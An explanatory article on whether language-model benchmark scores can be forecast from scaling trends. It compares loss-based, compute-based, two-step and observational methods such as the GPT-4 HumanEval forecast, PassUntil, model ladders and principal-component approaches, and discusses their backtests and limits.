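# Can a language model's benchmark scores be predicted from scaling trends?

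## What is predicted, and why a score is harder to predict than loss

A language model is a program that reads text and gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, so that the tokens that actually come next get higher probabilities. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) points out that a large training run is so expensive that a developer can usually afford it only once. So developers train small models first, fit a formula to the results, and use it to predict the results of the larger model they plan to build. This formula is called a scaling law, and using it beyond the range of the fitted models is called extrapolation.

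Extrapolation works well for loss, the quantity that training reduces. But buyers, regulators and safety teams mostly want to know how many exam questions the model will answer correctly, or how many of the programs it writes will run.

### Loss and the law it follows

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, averaged over every token in the text. With natural logarithms, a token's loss is 0 if the model gave it a probability of 1, 0.69 for a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 for 0.01. A lower loss is better. Raising the probability of a correct token from 0.01 to 0.02 lowers the loss, even though the model would still almost never produce that token.

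Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. For the usual kind of model, it is roughly 6 times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, so its training compute was about 6 × 10²³ FLOP.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the loss law in its common form:

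L(C) = aC^b + c

Here C is training compute and L is the loss at the end of training. Researchers find a, b and c by fitting the equation to results from small models. Because b is negative, every tenfold increase in compute shrinks aC^b by the same factor. As an invented example, suppose b is −0.1, c is 1.7 and aC^b is 1.0 for the smallest model. Ten times the compute brings aC^b down to 0.79, a hundred times to 0.63, and a thousand times to 0.50. The loss therefore falls from 2.70 to 2.49, 2.33 and 2.20, with each tenfold increase in compute lowering it by less than the one before.

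The constant c is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes. After the words "my sister's name is", even a perfect model can only spread its probability over names. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, call c the irreducible loss and interpret it as the entropy of the text, or how unpredictable the text itself is. They interpret aC^b, the reducible loss, as a measure of how far the model's probabilities still are from the true ones. This interpretation assumes that an infinitely large model with unlimited data would match the true probabilities exactly. They could not get a meaningful estimate of c for natural language from the models of the time.

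Leaving out the constant c makes forecasts much less accurate, though. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) used a fit to small models from the public Pythia family to predict larger ones. Without c, the forecast for the 12-billion-parameter model was 0.50 too low. Including c cut the average relative error on models held out of the fit for testing from about 22% to about 6%.

A scaling law based only on compute also assumes that developers split compute between model size and data in a consistent way. Chinchilla used about the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, with a quarter of the parameters and over four times the tokens, and it was clearly better. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore gave parameters and tokens separate terms, again with a constant for the entropy of text. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that this formula's forecasts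 got worse as the compute gap widened between the models used to fit it and the held-out models.

Still, a careful loss forecast can be very accurate. The Marin project trained Delphi, a series of open models, with one recipe at budgets from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOP. According to the model card for one of them, marin-community's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the project recorded a forecast of the largest model's final loss in advance, using 300 times less compute than that model's training run, and the forecast was within 0.2% of the actual loss.

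### Scores have a floor and a ceiling

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare models. Researchers call a model's score on these tasks its downstream performance, to distinguish it from training loss. Two common scores are accuracy and pass rate. Accuracy is the share of questions a model answers correctly, as on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, or GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Pass rate is the share of a model's attempts at a programming problem that pass the problem's tests, as on HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises.

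No score can rise above 100%, and on a four-option exam pure guessing already earns 25%. A straight line ignores both limits. Drawn through scores of 40%, 50% and 60% at successive tenfold increases in compute, it reaches 110% five steps later. The usual replacement is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

score = f + (h − f) / (1 + e^(−k(x − m)))

The floor is f and the ceiling is h. The curve is halfway between them at x = m, and k sets its steepness there. The input x depends on the method. In one-step prediction, x is the logarithm of training compute, so the curve predicts score directly from compute. Two-step prediction uses the loss law to predict loss from compute, then a sigmoid to predict score from loss. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) treats the two-step method as the traditional one and uses loss on the benchmark's own questions as the intermediate quantity.

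The sigmoid and the two steps are modeling choices. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) predicts the score directly from compute, using a power law for the logarithm of accuracy, provided that the ratio of tokens to parameters stays fixed. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that the step from loss to score relies on two strong assumptions: that one average loss contains everything relevant to every task, and that a sigmoid is the right shape.

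The larger problem arises when all the small models score about as well as guessing, because their flat scores fit almost any sigmoid that rises later. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) fitted an ordinary sigmoid to the GSM8K accuracy of the Delphi models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOP and extended it to the largest Delphi model, which scored 25.9%. The forecast was 13 percentage points too low, a relative error of about 50% (the gap divided by the true score). When they included models of up to 10²² FLOP, a tenth of the largest model's compute, the forecast was still 12 points too low. The Marin project had forecast the final loss of the same series of models to within 0.2%.

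### Emergence, and a smooth cause with an abrupt effect

A score that stays near chance over a range of model sizes and then rises quickly is an example of emergence. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues defined an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have, and concluded that one could not predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. On MMLU, the models they compared did no better than guessing up to about 10²² FLOP of training compute, and substantially better at 3–5 × 10²³ FLOP.

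One example is Word in Context, which tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, scored at chance even at full size. Its developers suspected the architecture or the training objective, and suggested a different design. Google's PaLM later beat chance without such a redesign, using roughly ten times GPT-3's compute, so GPT-3's flat scores did not mean that further scaling would fail.

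A benchmark score can jump even if the model improves gradually. Suppose an answer needs ten correct steps in a row, each step independently has the same chance of being right, and there is no partial credit. The chance of a correct answer is then the chance per step raised to the tenth power. Raising the chance per step from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95 raises the score from 0.1% to 11% to 60%.

| Chance of getting one step right | Loss per step | Chance of getting all ten right |
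|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.1% |
| 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.6% |
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 2.8% |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 60% |

Suppose a question takes ten independent steps, and the model must get all of them right. Raising its accuracy per step from 0.5 to 0.6 adds half a percentage point to its expected score, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 24 points. Early improvements are even harder to see on a small benchmark. On 100 such questions, a model with 0.5 accuracy per step scores zero about nine times in ten, and a model with 0.6 scores zero more than half the time, so the two will often get the same score even though the second is better.

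Wei and colleagues noted in 2022 that all-or-nothing scoring can hide gradual progress and make it look like emergence. A year later, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo proposed that emergence comes mainly from the researcher's choice of metric. They tested models from the GPT-3 family on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Performance jumped with scale when they scored whole answers, but improved steadily when they rescored the same outputs by the number of wrong digits. With more test questions, they found that even the small models scored above chance on whole answers. They also examined a collection of claimed emergent abilities from BIG-Bench, a suite of over 200 benchmarks, and found that more than 92% appeared under just two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice. Their mathematical explanation assumes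 that steps succeed or fail independently, which they acknowledge is untrue and only an approximation.

Not everyone accepted the conclusion. Wei and colleagues had judged all-or-nothing scoring an incomplete explanation at best, since jumps also occur on classification tasks, which have no intermediate steps to credit. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues objected to the smoother metrics themselves. One such metric is the Brier score, the squared distance between a model's probabilities and the right answer, where lower is better. On four-option questions, a model that always puts all its probability on option A averages 1.5, while one that always spreads it evenly averages 0.75, so the score can improve by half without the model learning anything about the questions. Du and colleagues found that some jumps remain under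 continuous metrics and, as *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) recounts, tied them to a threshold in the training loss.

This dispute has a limited effect on forecasting. Even if Schaeffer and his co-authors are right that something measurable improves before the score does, a forecaster who tracks it still has to convert it into a score. The conversion is known exactly in the ten-step example, but on a real benchmark nobody knows how many steps each question takes or how errors in one step affect the next. Wei and colleagues likewise noted that loss on emergent tasks improved while accuracy stayed flat, but that this did not let them predict where accuracy would start to rise sharply.

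### What "predictable" can mean

The claim that benchmark scores are predictable often means different things in different papers, and evidence for a weak version of it does not support a strong one.

The weakest version of the claim that scores are predictable is that a curve fits models whose scores the researcher already has. Such a fit is easy to get with enough adjustable numbers and few models. Van Adrichem and colleagues fitted a sigmoid to the scores of the two smallest Qwen2.5 models on AIME, a mathematics competition. Extended to the 32-billion-parameter model, the curve predicted a score close to 100%, but the model scored 12%.

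Whether a curve extends to larger models is therefore a separate question, which has to be tested on a held-out model. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) describes the standard check, backtesting, which fits the curve without the model that used the most compute and then compares the forecast with that model's actual score. In its test on pass rates, forecasts were useful when the fit included models within about a factor of 100 of the target's compute. The errors grew when the fit included only smaller models, so a reported forecast error means little without the compute gap between the target and the largest model in the fit.

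A forecast may also be accurate for an average score but wrong for the individual tasks in it. If ten tasks each jump from 0% to 100% at a different scale, their average rises in steps of ten points. Someone could extend that trend and predict the average well without knowing which task will jump next. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work that found clearer trends in averages over dozens of benchmarks than in single tasks. OpenAI noted that performance on an individual HumanEval problem may even get worse with scale. An average is therefore adequate for comparing training recipes but a poor guide to whether a model will have a particular dangerous ability.

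Finally, forecasts differ in whether the researcher recorded them before the result existed. In a backtest, the researcher can already see the result, and may unintentionally favour the forecast when choosing which models to drop or which formula to report. OpenAI registered its HumanEval forecast for GPT-4 before training ended, and Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, published their fitted formulas in advance so that later models could test them.

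Forecasts also differ in what the forecaster must know beforehand. A forecast from compute can be made before the large run begins, but it requires knowing the planned compute budget and having smaller models built by the same recipe. A model family such as Llama-2, with versions of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, offers only three points to fit. Outsiders often don't even know the budget. OpenAI, for example, did not disclose GPT-4's size or training compute.

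Ruan and colleagues get around this by starting from a model's scores on other benchmarks, which anyone with access to the model can measure. Their method allows comparison across developers, but the model must already exist, or the forecaster must first guess those other scores. A forecast from release dates needs the least information, only past scores and the dates of the models that earned them. It can cover models that no one has designed yet, but it depends on developers continuing to add compute and improve their methods at roughly the past rate.

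## Forecasts from smaller models built by the same recipe

Models built by the same recipe share the same architecture, data mix and training settings, and differ mainly in size. The best-known forecast from such models is OpenAI's 2023 prediction of how GPT-4 would do on HumanEval. It relied on models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

### The GPT-4 forecast

OpenAI did not fit a curve to the pass rate itself. It took the logarithm of the pass rate on each problem, averaged the logarithms over a group of problems, and fitted a power law to the result:

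−mean(log pass rate) = αC^(−k)

Here C is training compute, and α and k are positive constants estimated from the fit. The left side is zero for a model that passes every time and grows as the model passes less often.

As an invented example, suppose the left side is 1.6 for a model with 1/1,000 of the target's compute, and that it halves with every 100-fold increase in compute. A 1,000-fold increase is 1.5 such steps, so the left side shrinks by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8, to roughly 0.57. The pass rate is therefore forecast to rise from e^(−1.6), or 20%, to e^(−0.57), or 57%.

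Those percentages are geometric means, which differ from the averages developers usually publish. If a model passes one problem 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, its ordinary average is 50% but its geometric mean is 30%. The formula can't include a problem that a model never solves, because zero has no logarithm. OpenAI therefore used only problems that every model in the fit solved at least once in a large number of attempts.

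To forecast GPT-4's performance on HumanEval, OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six buckets by how difficult smaller models found them. It plotted only the third-easiest bucket, where the forecast was very accurate. According to OpenAI, the forecasts for the other buckets did almost as well, except that GPT-4 fell short on the easiest one. OpenAI did not forecast GPT-4's published HumanEval score of 67%, which is an ordinary pass rate on the whole benchmark. Still, it registered the forecast before training ended and used only information from before training began, so the result is strong evidence for the narrow claim that smaller models could predict GPT-4's performance on most of these buckets.

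The same report lists Hindsight Neglect as an example of a capability that remains hard to predict. In this task, the model must judge whether someone was right to take a bet, given the odds, when the outcome went against the odds. The task comes from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. Accuracy fell with scale among earlier models, so extrapolation would have predicted a further drop, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

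### Measuring scores that are almost zero

OpenAI published little about its method. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce the idea publicly in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, and gave a reason to expect this kind of power law. The probability that a model writes a particular answer is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, so the negative logarithm of that probability is the sum of the token losses. If every token's loss falls as the same power of model size, with no irreducible part, the sum follows that power law too. The argument assumes that one correct answer is far more likely than all the other correct answers, which is doubtful for programs, since many programs can pass the same tests.

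PassUntil is a method for measuring the success rates of small models that almost never succeed. Instead of giving a model a fixed number of attempts, it samples answers until one or two pass, then estimates the success rate by dividing the number of passes by the number of attempts. With a cap of 100,000 attempts, it can detect success rates near 0.001%, where an ordinary test would record zero. It does not suit multiple-choice questions, because random guessing among four options soon produces a pass.

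Hu and colleagues fitted curves to the results of models with 0.03 to 1.5 billion parameters and used them to predict the results of a model with 2.4 billion. They tried fitting one curve per benchmark, and also fitting one per problem and averaging the predictions. For problems the small models could not solve often enough, they estimated the pass rate from the loss on a reference solution.

| Benchmark and training data | Measured pass rate | One curve per benchmark | One curve per problem |
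|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, first data mix | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval, second data mix | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Date Understanding, second data mix | 0.35% | 0.38% | 0.35% |
| Emoji Movie, second data mix | 0.26% | 0.24% | 0.31% |

The paper's headline figure of 0.05% is the relative error on the first row. The same method had a relative error of about 3% on HumanEval with the other data mix and 19% on Emoji Movie, where the single curve did better. Because training data grew in proportion to model size, the 2.4-billion-parameter target model used only about 2.6 times the compute of the largest model in the fit. PassUntil therefore shows that small models' failures contain a usable trend, but not that the trend holds over a compute gap as large as GPT-4's.

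A method from November 2026 makes the problems easier instead of sampling more. Van Adrichem and colleagues give the small models hints, such as part of a worked solution or a stronger model's help in choosing each token, so that their scores rise above zero. They then fit one sigmoid whose input combines compute and the amount of help, and set the help to zero to forecast the real benchmark. Using the same small Delphi models, the method came within 3 points on the GSM8K forecast that an ordinary sigmoid had put 13 points too low. Across Delphi and several families of chat and reasoning models, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3. The method requires a correct solution to every problem, or a model that is already much better at the task. The forecasts were also backtests, made for models whose scores were already known.

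### Going through loss

In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) used two-step prediction for multiple-choice questions. They trained a "ladder" of 16 small models, combining four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, with four amounts of data. They used the ladder to predict the scores of two models from the open OLMo 2 family, one with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens and the other with 13 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion. Training the ladder took less than 1% of the compute used for the two larger models combined.

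The first step predicts the loss on the text of the correct answers, from the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

task loss = A/N^a + B/D^b + E

The second step turns this loss into accuracy with a sigmoid. Bhagia and colleagues could fit the sigmoid to about 1,400 snapshots saved during training, because even a half-trained model has both a loss and an accuracy. The two-step method has the advantage of getting far more data out of the 16 training runs.

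Averaged over eight benchmarks, the forecasts missed by 3.8 percentage points for the 7-billion-parameter model and 4.2 for the 13-billion one. The errors varied widely between benchmarks. On MMLU they were 0.6 and 0.3 points, while on ARC-Challenge, a set of hard school science questions, they were 10.4 and 11.1. The ARC-Challenge errors began in the first step of the forecast, which predicted too high a loss.

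The MMLU result applies only to a format in which the model is given each answer option separately. The researchers computed the loss on the text of each option and counted the option with the lowest loss as the model's choice. In the other common format, the prompt lists all the options and the model picks a letter. Small models score at about chance level in that format, so the ladder has no trend to extend. To forecast that score, Bhagia and colleagues had to use snapshots from the target models' own training, up to about half of the smaller target's run and a quarter of the larger one's. The errors were then 0.3 and 0.4 points, but the developer has spent much of the training money by that stage.

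Predicting in two steps can also magnify errors. In one variant, Bhagia and colleagues replaced the task loss with a measure that also accounts for the wrong answers. On PIQA, a benchmark of two-option questions about everyday physical tasks, a value of 0.69 corresponds to guessing and 0.65 to 83% accuracy. A relative error of 0.6% in the first step became an error of 2.9% in the final accuracy.

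It is also not obvious beforehand which loss to use. Using the loss on general web text as the intermediate measure reduced the ARC-Challenge error for the smaller target from 10.4 points to 0.9, but increased the errors on MMLU and HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense. The paper suggests checking how much a benchmark's loss fluctuates between the last snapshots of the largest ladder model, since this fluctuation correlated at 0.82 with the relative error of the second step across ten tasks. I would not rely on that figure, because the published numbers give a correlation of only about 0.3 when one task, Winogrande, is excluded.

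### Going straight from compute to score

Bhagia and colleagues also tried predicting accuracy directly from N and D, without first predicting the loss. The average error rose above 30 points even though the direct version was worse on only four of the eight benchmarks, so a few fits must have failed completely. On CommonsenseQA, for example, the fitted curve did not change with model size.

A year later, Krajewski and colleagues at Apple reached the opposite conclusion in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. Their formula is

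−log Q = A/C^α

where Q is accuracy and C is compute. It is nearly OpenAI's formula, except that they take the logarithm of the average score instead of averaging the logarithms. A problem that no small model solves therefore does no harm. On multiple-choice benchmarks they first rescale accuracy so that guessing counts as zero. With four options, a raw score of 40% becomes 20%, because the model has covered a fifth of the distance from 25% to 100%.

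The researchers trained 130 models, the largest with 17 billion parameters, and tested the formula on twelve benchmarks. They fit it to models trained with up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, then predicted the scores of held-out models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The predictions were off by 2.0 points on average, with errors of 1.7 points on HumanEval and 5.6 on GSM8K, the largest of the twelve. When the researchers compared methods on their own models, the average error was 1.5 points for one-step prediction and 4.4 and 4.7 points for two versions of two-step prediction.

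They also tried a more flexible one-step formula that lets the curve bend. In the direct comparison, it fitted the smaller models more closely than the simple formula did, but its forecasts were slightly worse, with an average error of 2.0 points. Each formula was more accurate on six of the twelve benchmarks, so the reasons to prefer the simple one are its smaller average error and its steadiness when they changed the cutoff for the fit.

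### Why the two tests disagree

The two groups ran quite different tests under the same name.

| | Bhagia and colleagues | Krajewski and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 16 | 130 |
| Numbers to fit in the one-step formula | 7 | 2 |
| Tokens per parameter | 20 to 200 in the ladder, about 570 and 380 in the targets | 20 in the main test |
| Compute of the target, relative to the largest model in the fit | about 80 and 200 times | up to 6.7 times |
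| Near-chance scores | kept | dropped if less than 5 points above chance |
| Average one-step error | over 30 points | 1.5 to 2.0 points |
| Average two-step error | 3.8 and 4.2 points | 4.4 and 4.7 points |

Bhagia and colleagues fitted the seven parameters of their one-step formula to 16 final scores. The formula could not use the 1,400 snapshots, so its failure is stronger evidence against fitting a flexible formula to too little data than against predicting in one step. Krajewski and colleagues fitted only two parameters and had many more runs. They also excluded the flattest and noisiest part of the curve, which improves the fit but means the method needs small models that already score clearly above chance.

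Keeping the ratio of data to model size fixed seems to matter less. Krajewski and colleagues extended their formula to have separate terms for parameters (N) and training tokens (D), as Bhagia and colleagues had done, and fitted it to models with varying ratios. The average error was 1.8 points on held-out models, which included all those with the highest ratio, 160 tokens per parameter. One-step prediction can evidently work with varying ratios if there are enough runs.

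The direct formula's error of 2 points was measured at 6.7 times the compute, so a developer cannot infer from it how large the error would be at 200 times. Krajewski and colleagues also warn that fits are brittle below a compute threshold that differs from task to task. The two-step method kept its average error near 4 points across gaps of 80 and 200 times. The direct formula looks like the better choice when a developer has many runs and a nearby target, but the evidence favours predicting loss first when there are only a handful of small models and the target is distant, at least on multiple-choice questions.

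A forecast from smaller models holds only for larger models built by the same recipe. When Krajewski and colleagues trained a second set of models on web text alone, the curves for general question answering stayed smooth, but scores on code and mathematics fell to chance.

Researchers have continued to forecast scores in two steps, with some success. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) predicted loss and then accuracy for each of 17 tasks, and combined the predictions into a forecast for CORE, an average over 22 tasks. The forecast of 0.384 was very close to the measured score of 0.387, though this comparison covers only the average.

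### Looking for a better intermediate measure

If loss is the weak point of two-step prediction, a different intermediate measure might help. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) measures how well a model predicts each token of a solution written by an expert or a stronger model. One of its 80 measures is how often the solution's next token is among the model's five most likely, with some tokens given more weight than others. A model that cannot yet solve a problem may still predict its solution's tokens well, so these measures can improve while the benchmark score stays at zero.

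They tested the idea on snapshots from one training run of OLMo-3-7B. Using the first 80,000 steps, they fitted curves that predict accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks from the proxy measure, then checked the predictions at step 1.4 million, about 18 times further into training. The average error was 2.4 points, compared with 5.9 for curves based on loss and 5.5 for curves based on compute. The proxy curve was the most accurate of the three on five of the ten benchmarks. On HellaSwag it was off by 0.3 points and the other two by more than 9, but on OpenBookQA it was off by 6.9 points while the compute curve was almost exact.

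Patel and colleagues found no single measure that works best everywhere, so a forecaster has to use the early snapshots to choose one. They did not test accuracy forecasts on hard reasoning benchmarks. More importantly for a developer, all the snapshots came from a model of one size. The result could help someone decide whether to continue a run already under way, but it does not yet show that curves from a small model would hold for a large one.

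## Forecasts from public models of many makers

Researchers who cannot afford to train a series of small models can download models that others have trained. Pooling these gives a forecaster far more data points than the three to five sizes in a typical family. But the pooled models also differ in data and training methods, so compute alone may not explain why one outscores another.

### One curve through everyone's models

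*How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* (2024), by David Owen of the research group Epoch AI, predicts benchmark scores directly from compute. According to Ruan and colleagues, Owen fitted curves relating the two, using public models from different families. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) report that he could predict aggregate performance on BIG-Bench but not performance on individual tasks.

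Developers often train a small model on more text than is efficient, because a small model is cheaper to run afterwards. Owen adjusted for this by replacing each model's compute with the smallest amount that would reach the same loss under the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues.

Ruan and colleagues see a weakness in pooling models this way, because model families differ in how much capability they get from the same compute. A few rows from the paper's data show how large these differences can be.

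| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 3.9 × 10²³ | 31% | 76% |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 3.4 × 10²³ | 69% | 81% |
| Llama-2-7B | 8.4 × 10²² | 44% | 78% |
| Phi-1.5 | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 44% | 64% |

BLOOM used slightly more compute than Qwen1.5-14B but scored 38 points lower on MMLU. Some of that gap probably arose because BLOOM had too many parameters (176 billion) for so few training tokens (0.37 trillion), which Owen's adjustment would correct for. The adjustment would not explain why Phi-1.5 matched Llama-2-7B on MMLU with about a seventieth of the compute. The Phi models learned from synthetic data, and Ruan and colleagues suspect that they look so efficient because their compute figures exclude the compute used to generate that data. Phi-1.5 also scored 14 points lower than Llama-2-7B on HellaSwag, so no single correction to its compute would give the right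 forecast for both benchmarks.

### Replacing compute with other benchmark scores

Ruan and colleagues predict a model's score on a difficult task from its scores on ordinary benchmarks. They assume that a few underlying abilities determine all of a model's scores, and model families differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into those abilities.

The method starts with a table of scores that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The study's table covered eight benchmarks, including MMLU, HellaSwag, GSM8K and HumanEval, and 77 base models from 21 families. Base models haven't had the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions.

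The next step, principal component analysis, compresses each row into a few numbers called principal components, each a weighted sum of the benchmark scores. The first component uses the weights that capture as much as possible of the variation between models, and each later component captures as much as possible of what remains. Suppose three models score 30%, 50% and 70% on one benchmark and 20%, 40% and 60% on another. Each model's second score is ten points below its first, so one number per model is enough to reproduce both, and the first component captures all the variation. Adding a fourth model that scored 40% on the first benchmark and 60% on the second would break this pattern and make a second component necessary.

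In the real table, the first component captured nearly 80% of the variation and the first three about 97%. The first is roughly a weighted average of all eight benchmarks. The second gives more weight to mathematics and code, and the third mainly reflects programming. Within each model family, the first component rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of compute, but the lines differed between families.

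The third step fits a sigmoid from the components to the score on the target task:

P = w₁S₁ + w₂S₂ + w₃S₃ + b

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−P))

S₁, S₂ and S₃ are the model's three components, and the fit finds the weights w and the constant b. P is then a single capability value for that task. The researchers also allowed a floor above zero, but most fits did not need one. Without a floor, a model with P = −1 scores 27% and one with P = +1 scores 73%, a difference of 46 points. Raising P by another 2, from +1 to +3, adds only 22 points, bringing the score to 95%.

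Finally, the researchers convert P into more familiar units. They fit a straight line between P and the logarithm of compute using only the Llama-2 models, then use the line to estimate how much compute a Llama-2 model would need to reach a given P, which they call Llama-2-equivalent compute. On Word Unscramble, a task in which the model must restore a word from its shuffled letters, each tenfold increase in Llama-2-equivalent compute adds 2.0 to P. A Llama-2 model therefore needs ten times the compute to raise its score from 27% to 73%.

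### Tests on stronger models

To test the method, Ruan and colleagues fitted it to the 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama-2-7B and predicted the scores of the 30 stronger ones. They first tested it on four BIG-Bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent: Word Unscramble, questions in Persian, three-digit subtraction and two-digit multiplication. Forecasts from the components were much more accurate than forecasts from compute, even when the models in the fit scored only slightly above chance.

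Pooling families helped because a family with five sizes may have no model in the range where the score rises, which makes the rise look like a jump. With dozens of models, Ruan and colleagues could see a smooth but steep sigmoid. They also tried forecasting from compute within a single family, using Qwen1.5 for the language tasks and OPT for the arithmetic ones. For each family, the forecast was accurate on one task and failed on the other.

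The method did less well on IPA Transliterate, a task involving phonetic spelling, where the forecast did not exactly match the measured trend. The researchers suggest that their eight benchmarks may not cover the skill it needs. Their result for BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult BIG-Bench tasks, agrees with Pimpale and colleagues' account of Owen's findings. Compute alone predicted the average over these tasks reasonably well, possibly because averaging cancels much of the noise, but it misjudged the Phi models.

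The evidence on agents is much weaker. An agent benchmark tests whether a model can complete a task through many rounds of action, such as issuing commands and reading the results. The components predicted the scores of GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench, and of GPT-4 on AgentBoard, from models that scored more than 10 points lower. One or two held-out models per benchmark are too few to rule out luck. With a fifth of the AgentBench models held out, the forecasts were somewhat too low.

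They also tested whether the method could predict how much a prompting technique helps stronger models. In chain-of-thought prompting, the prompt includes worked examples so that the model writes out its reasoning before answering. Self-consistency samples several such answers and combines them, much like a vote. Ruan and colleagues fitted a separate curve for each technique on GSM8K, leaving GSM8K out of the benchmarks that make up the components. Their published formulas give these scores:

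| Prompting on GSM8K | Model equivalent to Llama-2-7B | Model equivalent to Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Examples without reasoning | 6% | 17% |
| Chain-of-thought | 17% | 61% |
| Chain-of-thought with self-consistency | 18% | 66% |

Chain-of-thought adds about 10 points at the lower level and 44 at the higher one, while self-consistency adds about 1 and 5. Someone who tried chain-of-thought only on weak models would greatly underestimate its value for stronger ones. Ruan and colleagues report that the curves they fitted to weak models matched the results of the held-out stronger models well.

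All these tests were backtests, and the researchers chose three components partly because that number gave the best forecasts in most experiments. The formulas they registered in May 2024 are therefore a better check. By September they had tested these formulas on 20 newer models from eight families, including Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen2-72B. The forecasts for the emergent tasks held up. The researchers called the GSM8K forecasts for prompting without reasoning "a bit off", but these followed the general trend and were more accurate than forecasts from compute.

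Ruan and colleagues also tried the method on newer, harder benchmarks and found the forecasts reasonable. They kept only benchmarks on which some existing models scored above a trivial level, so the test does not show how well the method works when every available model fails.

### The new model's other scores

The registered forecasts were less demanding than OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4, which used nothing measured on GPT-4 itself. Ruan and colleagues registered a formula that required a model's results on the eight ordinary benchmarks, so they could calculate a score for Llama 3.1 405B only after it was released and they had collected those results. Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024) make the same objection in *Sloth*, that the method predicts the remaining scores of a large model that someone has already trained and tested.

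Ruan and colleagues clarified in July 2024 that their predictions use standard benchmark metrics instead of training compute. This is easy to miss because the horizontal axis of their charts is in FLOP. GPT-4 has a place on that axis even though OpenAI never disclosed its compute, because its position is calculated from its benchmark scores. Using benchmark metrics also makes their comparison with compute somewhat uneven, since the components are calculated from scores that nobody has until the model is finished.

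A developer could in principle estimate the components from planned compute and then apply the sigmoid. This requires the line relating compute to components for the new model family, which is unknown until someone has tested models from that family. Pimpale and colleagues note that using an older family's line would make the forecast too low, because it leaves out later improvements in training methods.

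A backtest by Pimpale and colleagues gives some idea of how much this extra step reduces accuracy. They fitted curves to earlier models and tested them on later ones, using 38 models and six benchmarks. When they knew a later model's first component, calculated without the target benchmark, the root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large misses, was 6.8 points, compared with 10.2 for a forecast from compute. In a second test, limited to the best models at each level of compute, they first predicted the component from compute. The error was then 10.5 points, compared with 11.9 for predicting the score directly from compute. The two tests cover different models, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but most of the component's advantage over compute seems to come from having already tested the new model on other benchmarks.

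The method is still useful for a researcher who has invented a new benchmark or prompting technique and wants to predict how it will work on stronger models. The standard scores for those models are usually public, so the researcher only has to run the new test on weaker ones. Ruan and colleagues found that 12 carefully chosen models gave nearly the same curves as all 47, while randomly chosen ones did much worse.

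They list two further limits. The first is contamination, where benchmark questions end up in a model's training data. A model that has seen the GSM8K questions will have inflated components, so the method will forecast scores that are too high on other tasks. The second is the assumption that models within a family are equally efficient, which is doubtful when a developer changes the data or training between sizes.

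Polo and colleagues propose a compromise that can forecast a model's scores before the model exists. They assume that extra parameters and training tokens improve a given skill at the same rate in every model family, and that families differ only in their starting level. One smaller model from a new family is then enough to estimate that level and forecast a larger model's scores.

In *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025) build on this idea and add a range to each forecast. They used data on 285 models and held out larger ones, such as Llama-3-70B and Qwen2-72B, while keeping smaller models from the same families in the fit. Nearly all the 95% prediction intervals contained the measured score. The intervals were narrow on most benchmarks but wide on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and MuSR, which tests reasoning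 over long stories. The width comes mostly from variation in scores between similar models, so a more precise fit would narrow the intervals only slightly.

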